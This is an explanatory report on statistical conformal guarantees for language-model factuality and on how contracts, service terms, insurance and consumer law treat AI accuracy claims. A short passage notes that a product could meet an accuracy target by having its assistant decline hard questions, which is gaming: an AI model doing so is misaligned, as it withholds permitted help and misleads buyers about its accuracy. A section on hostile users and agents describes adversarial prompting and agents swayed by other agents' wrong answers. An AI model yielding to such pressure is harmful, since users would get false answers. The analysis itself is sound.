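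A deployer can protect itself against an unlucky calibration set by using a stricter threshold. With 99 examples, it could take the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The chance that the product's success rate is below 90% then falls from 46% to about 2.5%, so the deployer can say with more than 95% confidence that its product meets the target. However, the product has to delete more claims or list more departments. The guarantee in *Conformal Language Modeling* has this form, with a confidence level for the calibration set as well as a success rate for new prompts.

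This also explains why conformal prediction seems to need fewer examples than ordinary testing for very low error rates. A deployer can get a conformal guarantee of 1 error in 100,000 with 99,999 calibration examples, whereas the rule of three requires 300,000 outputs without an error. But with 99,999 examples, there is a 37% chance that the true error rate is above 1 in 100,000. To reduce that chance to 5% while using the highest calibration score as the threshold, the deployer needs 300,000 examples, as many as under the rule of three.

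### Saying it to a customer

Suppose that the deployer of the invented lease assistant, which made errors in 2.5% of its answers, wants to get below 1%. It calibrates conformal factuality on 1,000 answers with α = 0.01. The theorem then gives:

P(every claim shown is true) ≥ 0.99

This guarantee could easily be advertised in a misleading way. A customer could take "99% accurate" to mean that 99% of claims are correct, and would have no way to tell that it doesn't. "There is a 99% chance that this answer is correct" describes the one answer on the screen, while the theorem covers an average over all questions.

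"99% of our answers are correct" is closer, but it omits that a blank answer counts as a success. Suppose the filter deletes every claim in 30 answers out of 100. If one of the other 70 contains a false claim, the error rate among the answers that customers can read is 1.4%. The gap between that rate and the implied 1% widens as the filter blanks more answers.

A fair version would be longer:

> Before showing you an answer, Lease Assistant removes statements with low confidence scores. We set the cut-off using 1,000 customer questions, picked at random from September 2026, whose answers two lawyers had checked. If customers keep asking similar questions, we expect no more than about 1 in 100 to get an answer with a statement that the lease contradicts or does not support. We can't tell which answers those will be, and some topics may have more errors than others. The statements we remove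 may include true ones that matter to you.

Counting questions instead of answers accounts for blank answers. The deployer needs "we expect" and "about" because it has calibrated only once. With 1,000 examples and a 1% target, the standard deviation of the achieved error rate is about 0.3 percentage points, so a true rate of 1.3% would not be unusual. If the deployer used the 996th smallest score instead of the 991st, it could replace "we expect" with "we are 95% confident that" and drop "about". Either way, it must keep the condition about similar questions, because the proof depends on exchangeability.

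The statement also leaves out the word "guarantee". Statisticians use it correctly for this theorem, but a customer would probably take it to mean that the company will pay if an answer is wrong, and the theorem creates no such obligation.

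## When does a conformal guarantee fail or stop being useful?

A conformal guarantee can hold exactly even while one group of customers gets answers that are wrong more than half the time. It can also stop holding, with no visible sign, when customers' questions, the model or its settings change. Researchers have found fixes for both problems, but most delete more of each answer or require more checked examples.

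### Averages that hide a bad group

Take a product whose filter aims for answers without false claims 90% of the time. Nine prompts out of ten are easy, and 95% of the answers to them contain no false claim. The rest are hard, and only 45% of the answers to them contain none. The product meets its target:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all prompts. If the hard prompts are the ones about tax, an accountant who asks only about tax will get a false claim in 55% of answers.

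The accountant needs a conditional guarantee, which holds for a given kind of prompt. The strongest version would hold for every individual prompt, but Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) point out in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that this is impossible without strong assumptions about the data. The calibration set almost never contains the exact prompt a customer types. Unless similar prompts have similar error rates, the product could be wrong about that prompt every time, and nothing in the calibration data would reveal it. To promise 90% anyway, the filter would have to blank at least 90% of the product's answers to that prompt. It would have to do the same for nearly every other prompt, which would make the product useless.

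A guarantee for each group on a fixed list is possible:

P(every claim shown is true, given that the prompt is in group G) ≥ 1 − α, for every G on the list

The simplest way to get a guarantee for each group is to calibrate each group separately. In the example, the filter would delete more from answers to hard prompts and less from answers to easy ones. But a calibration set of 1,000 prompts would include only about 100 hard ones, so the standard deviation of the achieved rate for hard prompts would be about 3 percentage points instead of 1. Separate calibration also becomes awkward when groups overlap, as tax questions and questions in Spanish do.

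Cherian and colleagues handle overlapping groups by using quantile regression to fit a threshold that varies with features of the prompt. For a 90% target, the regression penalises a threshold that is too low for a calibration example nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The best fit leaves about 90% of the examples in each group at or below their thresholds.

The test used short biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, grouped by how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with the subject's fame, while the new method's error rate was close to the target in every group because it kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. The target allowed up to three false claims per biography, because a stricter one would have left too little text in some biographies.

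The deployer still has to choose the groups in advance. If nobody thought of leases with handwritten amendments, the guarantee doesn't cover them as a group.

### Lower targets and better scores

Cherian and colleagues also varied the target so that the filter keeps at least 70% of the claims in most answers. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter deleted nearly the whole answer at a 90% target but kept almost all of it at 63%.

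The product would have to show the 63% to the user. The method guarantees that these figures are accurate on average, so among answers labelled 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no unsupported claim. On medical questions, the labels ranged from 50% to 85%. This approach is more informative than a fixed 90% guarantee that leaves most answers nearly empty, but a patient reading the vaccine answer would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one unsupported claim.

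Better confidence scores avoid this trade-off. Cherian and colleagues learned how best to combine four existing scores, which raised the average share of claims kept at the 90% target from 24% to 39%. This required 1,421 labelled examples, and the filter still deleted most of the text. The text came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the filter would probably delete less of a stronger model's output.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies similar methods to products that return several candidate answers. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control, guarantees at least one correct answer in the set, using a threshold that depends on how difficult the prompt seems. The table shows how often the set contained a correct answer in the worst-performing group of prompts, with results for the stricter version of the method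 in the last column.

| Test | Target | One threshold | Varying threshold, no conformal correction | Conditional Factuality Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated prompts | 90% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 89.1% |
| Trivia questions | 75% | 56.7% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| School maths | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 88.8% |

On the real questions, letting the threshold vary produced nearly all of the improvement, and the conformal correction added less than a point. The maths result also required showing an average of 4.6 of the five candidate answers, which leaves the user to find the right one. A version that returns fewer answers reached 72.7% overall on the trivia questions, below its 75% target. It probably fell short because it cuts the set off after the best-scoring candidate, a step the theorem doesn't cover.

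### When customers ask different questions

If the share of hard prompts in the first example rises from 10% to 30%, the share of answers with a false claim doubles to 20%, even though the product is as accurate as before on each kind of prompt. The calibration examples are no longer exchangeable with the new prompts, so the proof no longer applies.

If the deployer knows the new mix of hard and easy examples, it can reweight the calibration set to match. Each hard example counts 30/10 = 3 times and each easy one 70/90 = 0.78 times, and the filter uses the threshold that covers 90% of the reweighted examples. This restores the target but loses some precision, because 1,000 examples with these weights are about as informative as 690 unweighted ones.

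In practice the deployer doesn't know the mix, and it may change from week to week. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights by comparing incoming prompts and answers with those in the calibration set, without anyone having to check the new answers. It combines estimates from shorter and longer stretches of recent use and favours those that have performed best.

They first simulated several patterns of drift, with a 90% target:

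| Method | Medical answers with no false claim | Claims kept | Biographies with no false claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Cherian and colleagues' group method | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

The group method should help when only the mix of its chosen groups changes. In these tests it was too strict on medical questions and far too lenient on biographies, so deployers shouldn't rely on it to handle drift.

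Hu and colleagues also used 1,450 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, calibrating on the earlier half and testing on the later half. The fixed threshold and the group method were below the 90% target most of the time. CoFact also fell short for the first 50 steps, while it had little new data to learn from, and came close to the target after about step 150. Customers who used the product during those early steps would not have got the promised 90%.

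CoFact also assumes that a given answer to a given question is as likely to be true as it was at calibration, so a change in tax law would break the guarantee. The calibration set must include some prompts like the new ones, because reweighting cannot make up for a topic with no examples. The guarantee covers the average over the whole period and may not hold in any particular week.

The paper's proof also supports a weaker guarantee than its main theorem states. If v is the average change in the mix of prompts per step, the gap between the actual error rate and the target shrinks with v^(2/3) according to the theorem, but the proof supports only v^(1/3). For v = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants and other terms.

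### When only the settings change

A conformal guarantee can fail if the model's settings change after calibration, even if the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and quantization, which rounds the model's numbers to save memory. They tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions, aiming for lists of answers that included the right one 90% of the time. The lists did so 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same for calibration and use. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

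The failures were concentrated at low temperatures, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. If that answer is wrong, the right answer's probability can fall below a cut-off that the deployer chose at a higher temperature.

These figures are for one deployment setting. In other tests, the mismatch did little harm or made the lists longer than necessary. Multiple-choice tests also can't measure how badly a free-text filter would do, although such a filter often relies on a model's scores too. A deployer can protect itself by calibrating under every setting it might use and applying the most cautious threshold, but this makes the lists longer. It also works only for settings the deployer knows about, and the developer of a rented model may change the settings without notice.

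### Filters on answers from documents

The invented lease assistant finds passages in a document and writes an answer from them. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* tested conformal filters on such systems, using biographies, competition maths and questions typed into Google. The model was always given the right reference text, so retrieval failures couldn't affect the results. Even so, at high targets the filters kept few of the true claims and often left answers empty or too thin to be useful.

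An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee, so the paper proposes extra measures. These include the share of answers that keep at least one claim, the error rate among those answers, and the share that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. A deployer that advertises a conformal guarantee should publish all three.

The paper also compared two calibration sets of 50 examples each. One came from the same model as the test answers, and the other reused GPT-4 answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments. With the GPT-4 set, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, and the drop was largest in maths. Chance can easily move the rate by 4 points with so few examples, but the results suggest that a deployer shouldn't calibrate on another model's answers.

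In a harsher test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones. The share of answers without a false claim dropped sharply as the replacements increased. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set brought that share back to the target, but many more answers were empty. Adding too few left the share below the target, so a deployer would have to guess how much misleading material to expect.

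On the biographies, a small model that only checks whether a document supports a claim did at least as well as large language models at scoring claims. It used less than a hundredth of the computation, so filters should cost less to run.

### Making claims vaguer instead of deleting them

A filter can only keep a claim or delete it. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make doubtful claims less specific instead. Their system asks a model the same question 100 times and groups the answers by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the most similar ones until the set covers a share of the 100 determined by calibration. Another model then writes a statement that fits the answers in the set and excludes the rest.

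When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often answered Kyiv, which is wrong. The next, less specific version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. Only "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was correct.

With this method, a small Llama model scored higher on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%. The comparison favours vague answers, though, because an answer only had to be consistent with the right one to count as correct. The small model also answered every question, while a version that declined when unsure had to leave many unanswered.

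Whether a vaguer answer helps depends on the customer's decision. A tenant who learns that the notice period is "between three and six months" can safely give six months' notice. "Several months" would be just as true but much less useful. One advantage of vagueness over deletion is that the reader can often see that something is missing.

The full process takes a lot of computation because each answer requires 100 samples and several further model calls. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a model to do the rewriting in one step. A deployer using this model would need to calibrate it separately, because the original guarantee applies only to the full process.

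### Who decided what was true

The guarantee from all of these methods is agreement with whoever labelled the calibration examples. In Cherian and colleagues' medical tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Language models had also written many of the reference answers. The 90% figure in those tests therefore means that, in 90% of the filtered answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo would find no claim unsupported by the reference answer.

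A lenient grader makes the true error rate higher than the promised one. If it misses half of the answers that contain an error, a promised rate of 10% becomes a true rate of 20%. The problem is probably worst when the same model scores and grades the claims, because a popular misconception can get a high score and then pass the check. A grader that is too strict harms the guarantee less, but makes the filter delete more true claims.

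Human labels don't fully solve this, because people disagree too. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* used gpt-5-nano as its grader and compared it with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The grader was about as reliable as a student, but a 95% guarantee means less when two people disagree on about a quarter of the labels.

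Graders can sometimes reasonably disagree about whether a claim is a hallucination. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the filter deletes the word "open-source" from a description of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and they count this as removing a hallucination. But Microsoft publishes the program's core source code under an open licence and distributes the finished program under a proprietary one.

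Expert labels are better but take longer to produce. If 1,000 calibration answers contain 18 claims each, checking them at a minute per claim takes 300 hours, and the deployer has to repeat the work when it changes models. The deployer still needs an ordinary audit of answers from actual use, which can reveal errors that come from bad labels or drift.

### Hostile users and agents

Conformal guarantees assume that users don't choose their prompts to make the product fail. A user who learns from each reply which kinds of questions cause errors can get wrong answers far more often than the promised rate, because those prompts are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. A deployer can add known attacks to its calibration set, but this makes the filter stricter for everyone and doesn't cover new attacks.

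Other AI systems can mislead a model too. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models saw other agents' unanimous wrong answers.

Conformal guarantees also weaken when an agent carries out a task in several steps. If an agent takes ten steps and each has a 95% guarantee, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 50%, or about 40% if failures are independent. A 95% guarantee for the whole task, calculated by adding up the risks of the steps, would require a 99.5% guarantee for each step. This assumes that each step's guarantee still holds after an earlier mistake, when the agent may face a situation unlike anything in the calibration set.

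The deployer can avoid adding up the error rates of individual steps by treating each complete task as one calibration example. It then needs hundreds of completed tasks that someone has checked from start to finish. It also needs the agent to stop before doing anything irreversible, because a filter that deletes doubtful sentences can't undo a flight booking.

### From research to products

None of the companies described so far has presented its accuracy claims as a conformal guarantee. A company that sold a conformal guarantee would have to tie it to a particular model version and settings, recalibrate after each change, and say how often the product returns nothing.

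Those conditions are easiest to meet for a narrow product with a fixed list of possible outputs, such as the email-routing tool. Its operator can later see which department handled each email, which provides fresh labels with little extra work, and a person can take over when the list of suggestions is too long. A general chatbot has no such easy source of labels and no person to take over.

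## What do contracts and service-level terms promise about accuracy?

Standard contracts for generative AI products promise almost nothing about accuracy. Most suppliers expressly refuse to warrant that outputs are correct, and their service levels cover availability and response time. A supplier can write an error rate into a negotiated contract, and the arithmetic is simple, but checking enough outputs to enforce the promise can cost more than the remedy is worth.

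### What users agree to

Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the online terms of 86 widely available tools. Companies exclude or limit warranties for 84 of the tools (97.7%) and try to rule out claims for negligence, meaning harm caused by carelessness, for 73 (84.9%). The terms of 58 tools (67.4%) include a merger clause, under which the written contract replaces anything the company said earlier. The terms of 50 tools contain all three provisions.

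The merger clause matters a lot here because companies mostly state error rates outside the contract. If a salesperson tells a law firm that an assistant is wrong 1% of the time, and the firm then accepts terms with a merger clause, a US court will generally not treat that figure as part of the contract. The firm probably can't sue for breach of contract, though the claim may still break consumer protection law.

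Customers who win a claim may not recover much, because the terms for 72 of the tools cap damages. For 24 tools, the cap is the amount the user paid; for 7, it is a fixed sum between $50 and $500; and for the other 41, it combines the two, such as $100 or three months' fees, whichever is greater. A cap equal to what the user paid is zero for a free product. Newman and Sawicki suggest that the combined version may be popular because drafters fear a court would refuse to enforce a cap of zero.

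The companies behind 83 tools also exclude categories of loss, usually including "consequential" damages, which follow indirectly from a breach. If a tenant relies on a wrong notice date from a tool and owes another year's rent, that rent may fall into an excluded category.

Just over half of the tools require arbitration (54.7%), and a similar share bar class actions (51.2%). These terms are less common here than in other online contracts, but they matter when an error causes each user a small loss. If a mistake costs each of 10,000 users $80, hardly any of them will bring a claim alone. For 47 tools, one party can also change the terms without meaningful notice, and so could suddenly remove an accuracy promise.

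Some of these clauses would not hold up in court, and few users know about them. Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms.

Most of these disclaimers are ordinary for software. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks online terms, found similar ones on 292 of 352 platforms in *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026), including Netflix, which makes no promise about picture quality. AI contracts differ more from other software contracts in whether the supplier promises that the product will work as its documentation describes. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 17% of AI contracts in one sample contained that warranty, compared with 42% of online software contracts generally.

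### Express warranties, implied warranties and "as is"

An express warranty is a promise the supplier makes, such as a stated error rate. An implied warranty is one the law adds unless the contract removes it. The two most important implied warranties in the US are merchantability, which means the product is fit for its ordinary purpose, and fitness for a particular purpose, which applies when the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer relies on the seller's judgement.

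Suppliers use the words "as is" to exclude the implied warranties. Without those words, a court might have to decide how many errors an ordinary chatbot makes and whether a given product makes more. The warranties come from the law on selling goods, which US courts don't always apply to online services, and that uncertainty gives suppliers another reason to exclude them.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model sales law that US states have adopted, a specific promise in a contract (an "express warranty") generally prevails over an "as is" clause in the same contract that contradicts it. A buyer who cares about the error rate is therefore better protected by a figure written into the contract than by one in a brochure.

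### What the developers' terms contain

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to consumers outside Europe, users accept the service "as is" and agree not to treat its output as a "sole source of truth". Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users agree not to rely on outputs without independently confirming them.

Google tells users not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice, and Microsoft said in its October 2025 terms that its Copilot chatbot was for entertainment purposes only.

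Business customers get slightly stronger promises. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" with their documentation, but not that their output will be accurate. OpenAI has since revised the agreement, but it still refused to warrant accuracy when ConductAtlas last checked, in July 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaim any warranty that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free".

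| Contract | Warranty about performance | Cap on damages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | none | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, consumers | none | six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | matches its documentation | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, businesses | none | 12 months' fees |

A consumer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, however much a wrong answer cost.

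A warranty that a model will conform to its documentation promises little about accuracy if the documentation warns that the model makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't breach the warranty. The warranty would be useful if the documentation stated an error rate, but a cautious supplier has a reason to leave the rate out, since the warranty would then hold the supplier to it.

OpenAI and Anthropic do promise business customers protection against one kind of bad output. If somebody sues a paying customer for infringing copyright or other intellectual property rights, the developer will, with some exceptions, defend the case and pay the damages, and the contract's liability cap doesn't apply. The developers treat factual errors differently, probably because these happen every day and the harm they cause depends on what the customer does with the answer. Few outputs lead to a copyright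 suit, and the developer chose the training data.

Suppliers promise even less for newer products. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, products still in testing come without warranties or protection against intellectual property claims. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, OpenAI added disclaimers for its financial products in September 2026.

Under these terms, a deployer that promises its customers more than the developer promised it bears the extra risk itself. If a deployer pays $50,000 a year for a model and owes its customers $400,000 for wrong answers, it can't recover the $400,000 from the developer, because the developer never warranted accuracy. Even if the developer had broken some other term, its liability would normally be capped at $50,000.

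Anthropic also requires business customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that repeat the warning almost word for word. A deployer can still promise an error rate alongside the warning if it presents the promise as a commitment to pay and not as a reason to stop checking.

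### What European and UK law adds

Consumers in the European Union and the UK have rights that a contract can't remove. The law firm EM Law (2026) explains that the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. These rules mostly apply to content the consumer has paid for.

The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 sets a similar minimum standard and also covers many services that people use in exchange for personal data. A supplier can fall below the standard only if it tells the consumer specifically how the product falls short and the consumer expressly and separately agrees. A line in the terms saying that outputs "may not always be accurate" is unlikely to be enough.

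The minimum standard doesn't require perfection. EM Law says a video game with a minor glitch meets it, but a car with a missing wheel doesn't. A paid chatbot that occasionally gets a date wrong is probably closer to the video game, while an assistant sold for reading leases is closer to the car if it misreads half the notice periods.

The requirement that a product be "as described" could make an advertised error rate binding. If a deployer tells UK consumers that its paid assistant is "99% accurate" but the assistant is right only 90% of the time, the product doesn't match its description, regardless of the contract's terms on accuracy.

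OpenAI's contracts reflect these rules. Its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK and Switzerland, have no "as is" clause. OpenAI commits to "reasonable skill and care" and acknowledges consumers' statutory rights, but gives the same warning about accuracy as it does elsewhere. The $100 cap applies only to people who use the service for business.

UK business customers have less protection, but suppliers still can't exclude all liability. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many exclusions to be reasonable, and EM Law advises that specific disclaimers are more likely to pass this test than general ones. A customer who acknowledges in the contract that some outputs will be wrong may also lose the right to complain about them, under a rule called contractual estoppel. Suppliers therefore have a reason to be honest about errors. "In our last audit, about 1 answer in 40 contained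 an error" is more specific than "outputs may be inaccurate", so it is probably a better defence and more useful to the customer.

### What service levels measure

Developers and cloud companies sign service-level agreements for AI that cover availability (whether the service is running) and sometimes speed, and they pay credits when they miss the agreed targets. Google and Microsoft have cloud agreements of this kind for their generative models, and in 2024 Microsoft added a commitment on how fast models generate text on some reserved capacity.

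A typical formula is:

availability = (total minutes in the month − minutes of unscheduled downtime) / total minutes in the month

Under a 99.9% uptime commitment, a service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month before the customer gets a credit. A chatbot that was always available but answered every question wrongly would still have 100% uptime. In a cloud agreement, "error rate" usually means the share of requests that fail because of a fault in the supplier's system, so a false answer counts as a success.

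Suppliers can promise availability because their machines automatically record every failure and customers can check those records against their own, but no machine produces an equivalent record of false statements.

### Why suppliers refuse, and what buyers reply

Some buyers now insist on more. Shelkey, a lawyer at Morgan Lewis, reports in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) seeing more deals with accuracy thresholds and duties to fix the product when it falls short. Shelkey doesn't name any, and such contracts are usually confidential, so it's hard to know how common they are or whether anybody has enforced one. Small customers probably can't get them. An article by two lawyers for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, written about two years after ChatGPT's launch, said negotiated deals with model developers were only for the largest customers.

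Bridge, Costales and colleagues, in *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, offer model clauses written from the buyer's side. They expect suppliers to give three reasons for refusing to promise accuracy:

- AI is probabilistic. The toolkit's reply is that the buyer can accept a statistical commitment instead of an absolute one.
- The parties may disagree about how to measure accuracy. The reply is to specify the method in the contract.
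- Accuracy depends on what the customer puts in. The reply is to limit the promise to certain tasks.

The objection about probability is the weakest. Manufacturers and insurers routinely make promises about random events, and a supplier only needs to know roughly how often an event happens to do the same. Disputes over measurement are a more serious problem, because even careful graders often disagree.

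The concern that error rates depend on inputs is also fair. If a customer starts uploading badly scanned leases, the error rate will rise even if the product hasn't changed. Limiting the promise to certain tasks helps only if the contract also describes the inputs.

A deployer that rents its model has another reason not to promise accuracy, one that isn't on the toolkit's list, because it would be promising the performance of something another company controls. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could update its services periodically, and a customer could terminate if an update materially reduced the services' functionality. That right lets the deployer leave, but it doesn't help the deployer keep its promise to its own customers in the meantime.

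### A clause that could work

The model clauses of Bridge and colleagues include a maximum hallucination rate, but they leave the number blank. The schedule that should define the tasks, the test set and the method of measurement is also still an empty placeholder. For the invented lease assistant, a complete clause might read:

> Each month, an independent lawyer approved by both parties will pick at random 400 of the answers Lease Assistant 4.2 gave the Customer about leases in English, and check them against the leases. An answer fails if it contains a statement that the lease contradicts or does not support. The lawyer will exclude and replace answers about pages that the lawyer cannot read. The Supplier misses the target if more than 12 answers fail, or if the Assistant declines more than 8% of the Customer's questions that month. For each miss, the Supplier will credit 10% of the month's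 fee. After two misses in a row, the Customer may end the contract and receive a refund of prepaid fees for the remaining term. The Supplier will not change the model or its settings without 60 days' notice.

A contract clause that promises an error rate has to define an error, because counting unsupported claims as errors can multiply the rate, as it did for Google's AI Overviews. The toolkit uses the stricter definition, which counts any output with an inaccurate, fabricated or unsupported claim as an error.

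The toolkit measures accuracy on an agreed set of test questions. This makes results comparable from month to month, and the supplier can't blame a poor result on a change in the customer's questions. But the supplier may tune the product to the test questions, and the customer's real ones may be different. A random sample of real answers avoids both problems, but the supplier then bears the risk that the questions get harder. The parties could share that risk by sampling real answers and excluding kinds of document not in use when they signed.

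Although the toolkit favours buyers, its clause has the supplier measure its own performance, and the parties settle disputes using the supplier's data. A buyer would be safer if an independent party measured performance.

The limit on refusals stops the supplier from meeting the target by having the assistant decline difficult questions. The toolkit includes such a limit for permitted tasks.

To protect the customer against updates, the toolkit gives it the right to stay on one version for 12 months, after which the supplier must give 90 days' notice before withdrawing that version. A deployer should agree to this only if its developer has promised to keep the version available for as long.

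The toolkit offers oddly limited remedies for errors. It sets credits of 10% to 50% of the monthly fee for poor availability, but none specifically for poor accuracy. If the supplier misses an accuracy target in two consecutive periods, the customer can end the contract and get a partial refund. The credits and refund don't replace the customer's other legal remedies, and the toolkit advises buyers not to concede this. Suppliers will usually want the credit to be the only remedy, and a deployer has good reason to insist on that if its own developer owes it nothing.

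Exclusions should be narrow enough that the accuracy promise still has some effect. Excluding "errors resulting from illegible scans" is reasonable, but excluding "errors resulting from the nature of AI" would cover every error. Wording elsewhere in the contract can have the same effect. Under the toolkit's fallback liability clause, included for suppliers who insist on one, the supplier is not responsible for the customer's reliance on outputs. Bridge and colleagues warn that this arguably removes responsibility even for breaches of an express warranty. The parties should state that the accuracy clause prevails if the two conflict.

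### How often would the supplier pay?

The limit of 12 errors in 400 answers is 3%, but a sample can miss or exaggerate the true rate. If errors are independent and the lawyer catches all of them, the number of failed answers follows a binomial distribution:

P(miss) = 1 − Σ C(400, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(400 − k), for k from 0 to 12

Here p is the true error rate, and C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are wrong.

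| True error rate | Chance of a miss in a given month | Chance of at least one miss in a year | Chance of two misses in a row in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 54% | 4% |
| 3% | 42% | over 99% | 82% |
| 4% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

A supplier whose product is wrong 2% of the time, well within the limit, will still probably miss the target by chance at least once a year. A service credit is a suitable remedy for such a miss because it is small. Termination after a single miss would be too harsh. Requiring two misses in a row cuts the chance of an undeserved termination to about 4% a year and still almost always catches a product with a 4% error rate.

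The hypothetical lease assistant, with its 2.5% error rate, would miss the target about one month in five. To reduce that to about one month in 20, its supplier could ask for a limit of 15 errors instead of 12. The buyer's monthly chance of catching a product with a 4% error rate would then fall from 81% to 54%. A larger sample would help both sides, but it would cost more.

The grader's mistakes shift these odds too. If the lawyer catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms, a product with a 4% error rate will appear to have a 3.2% rate and will miss the target only about half the time.

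For a contract worth $5,000 a month, each credit is $500. The supplier would pay about $31 a month on average if the true error rate is 2%, and about $406 if it is 4%. The supplier can add this expected cost to its price.

Checking the answers costs four times as much as the credit. At five minutes each, 400 answers take 33 hours to check, which comes to $2,000 a month if the reviewer charges $60 an hour. A clause like this therefore makes sense mainly for large contracts, or where the right to end the contract is worth more than the credit.

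A supplier with many small customers could instead pay for one audit of answers from all of them and give every customer a credit if the product fails it. This spreads the cost, but a customer with unusual leases could have a high error rate in a month when the product as a whole passes. Each customer would also need to let the auditor read its questions.

### Paying only for results

Another approach is to charge only when the product succeeds. In 2023 Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, began charging businesses 99 cents for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. Businesses pay nothing for conversations that Fin fails to resolve, which works like an automatic refund.

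But a conversation can count as resolved even if the answer was wrong. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more. A customer who believes a false answer about a refund deadline may do either. If an agent resolves 600 conversations and 15 of them end with a convincing mistake, the business pays $14.85 for those 15 and may have to deal with complaints later.

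Paying by result works better when success leaves a clear record. A deployer could charge for each processed invoice that the customer's accounts later confirm, or each software fix that passes the customer's own tests and stays in use for 30 days. A longer waiting period will expose more errors before the customer pays.

Ordinary consumer subscriptions don't offer refunds for errors. OpenAI and Anthropic both make payments non-refundable except where the law or their terms provide otherwise. Under OpenAI's European terms, a subscriber can cancel within 14 days of buying, without giving a reason, and get back the fee for the unused part of the period. Anthropic gives subscribers in Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan seven days. A customer unhappy about errors can use these rights, but a serious error may not appear until after the deadline.

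### Insurance

A deployer that can't afford to compensate customers when its system performs badly can insure against it. Munich Re, a German reinsurance company, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 through a product called aiSure. The supplier promises its customers a certain level of performance, and the insurer covers what the supplier owes them if the system falls short. The insurer has to examine the system before setting a price, so the customer gets some evidence that a company with money at risk has looked at the error rate.

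In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI systems, began offering insurance against losses from AI failures, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The policy could pay out if a system's performance dropped well below the level Armilla first measured, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The deployer still bears any losses from the original 5% of wrong answers, because both parties expected those errors.

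Other insurers have instead moved to exclude generative AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a general liability policy no longer covers certain injuries and damage arising from generative AI. These policies don't usually cover purely financial losses from bad advice anyway, so a deployer also has to check its professional liability policy.

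Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They can predict their total costs when losses are independent, as with house fires in different cities, but thousands of deployers may rent the same model, and a single faulty update could raise all their error rates on the same day. An insurer could limit how many policies depend on one model, but it would have to know which model each deployer uses and when that changes.

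## When does an accuracy claim break consumer protection law?

A merger clause can keep an advertised error rate out of the contract, but consumer protection law still applies to the advertisement. In the US, a company breaks that law if it makes a specific accuracy claim that misleads customers, or makes one without good evidence. In Europe, a company may also break the law by giving too little warning of errors. Regulators have brought only a few cases about AI on these grounds, and most have ended with the company changing its wording instead of paying a fine.

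### The deception test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in the US. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and states have similar laws. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that the FTC has used the same test for deception since 1984. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer decides.

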